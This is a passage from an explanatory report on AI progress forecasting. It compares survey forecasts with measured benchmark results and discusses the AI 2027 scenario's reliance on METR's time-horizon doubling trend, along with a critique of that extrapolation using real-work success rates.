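The new reference score of 24% was also too high. It came from OpenAI's disputed test, and Epoch later measured only about 10%. The forecast of 40% implied a gain of 0.75 in log-odds from 24%, but the gain from 10% to 40.7% was 1.82. The forecast was almost exactly right because two errors offset each other: forecasters started from too high a score and expected less than half of the progress that outsiders later measured.

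Cybench had no o3 score to prompt a revision, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch reviewed some respondents' reasons and found that many had not extended the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. OSWorld also had no new reference score, and its median forecast was 12.6 points too low. This suggests that forecasters updated only on the tests where o3 had set a new record, although the same training was likely to raise scores on others. RE-Bench was an exception, because its forecast was good even though its reference score barely moved.

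On most of the tests, the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result slightly more than 80% of the time, but outside benchmarks the intervals were much too narrow. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

The survey and the curves fitted by Pimpale and colleagues gave almost the same forecasts for SWE-bench Verified (88% and 87%) and Cybench (62% and 66%), and missed in the same directions. On RE-Bench, the survey's forecast of 1.1 was far more accurate than the curve's 0.73. Respondents who gave high forecasts for RE-Bench argued that its problems suited reasoning models and offered fast feedback, which a curve fitted mostly to older models could not account for.

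### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. The group's forecasts rely on extending METR's trend to much longer tasks, so they depend directly on the doubling time. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, well below the seven months METR had first reported. Over two years, a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 64, compared with about 11 for a seven-month doubling time.

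Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extensions greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies. According to figures OpenAI published in November, its coding agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50% horizon on real work at a few hours at most, whereas Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February.

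The same figures also show fast improvement, since the success rates were 23% and 13% in March and both roughly doubled or more in about seven months. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved. If they began handing over harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress, and a horizon calculated from them would grow too slowly. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it has to choose tasks that are cleaner than most real work.
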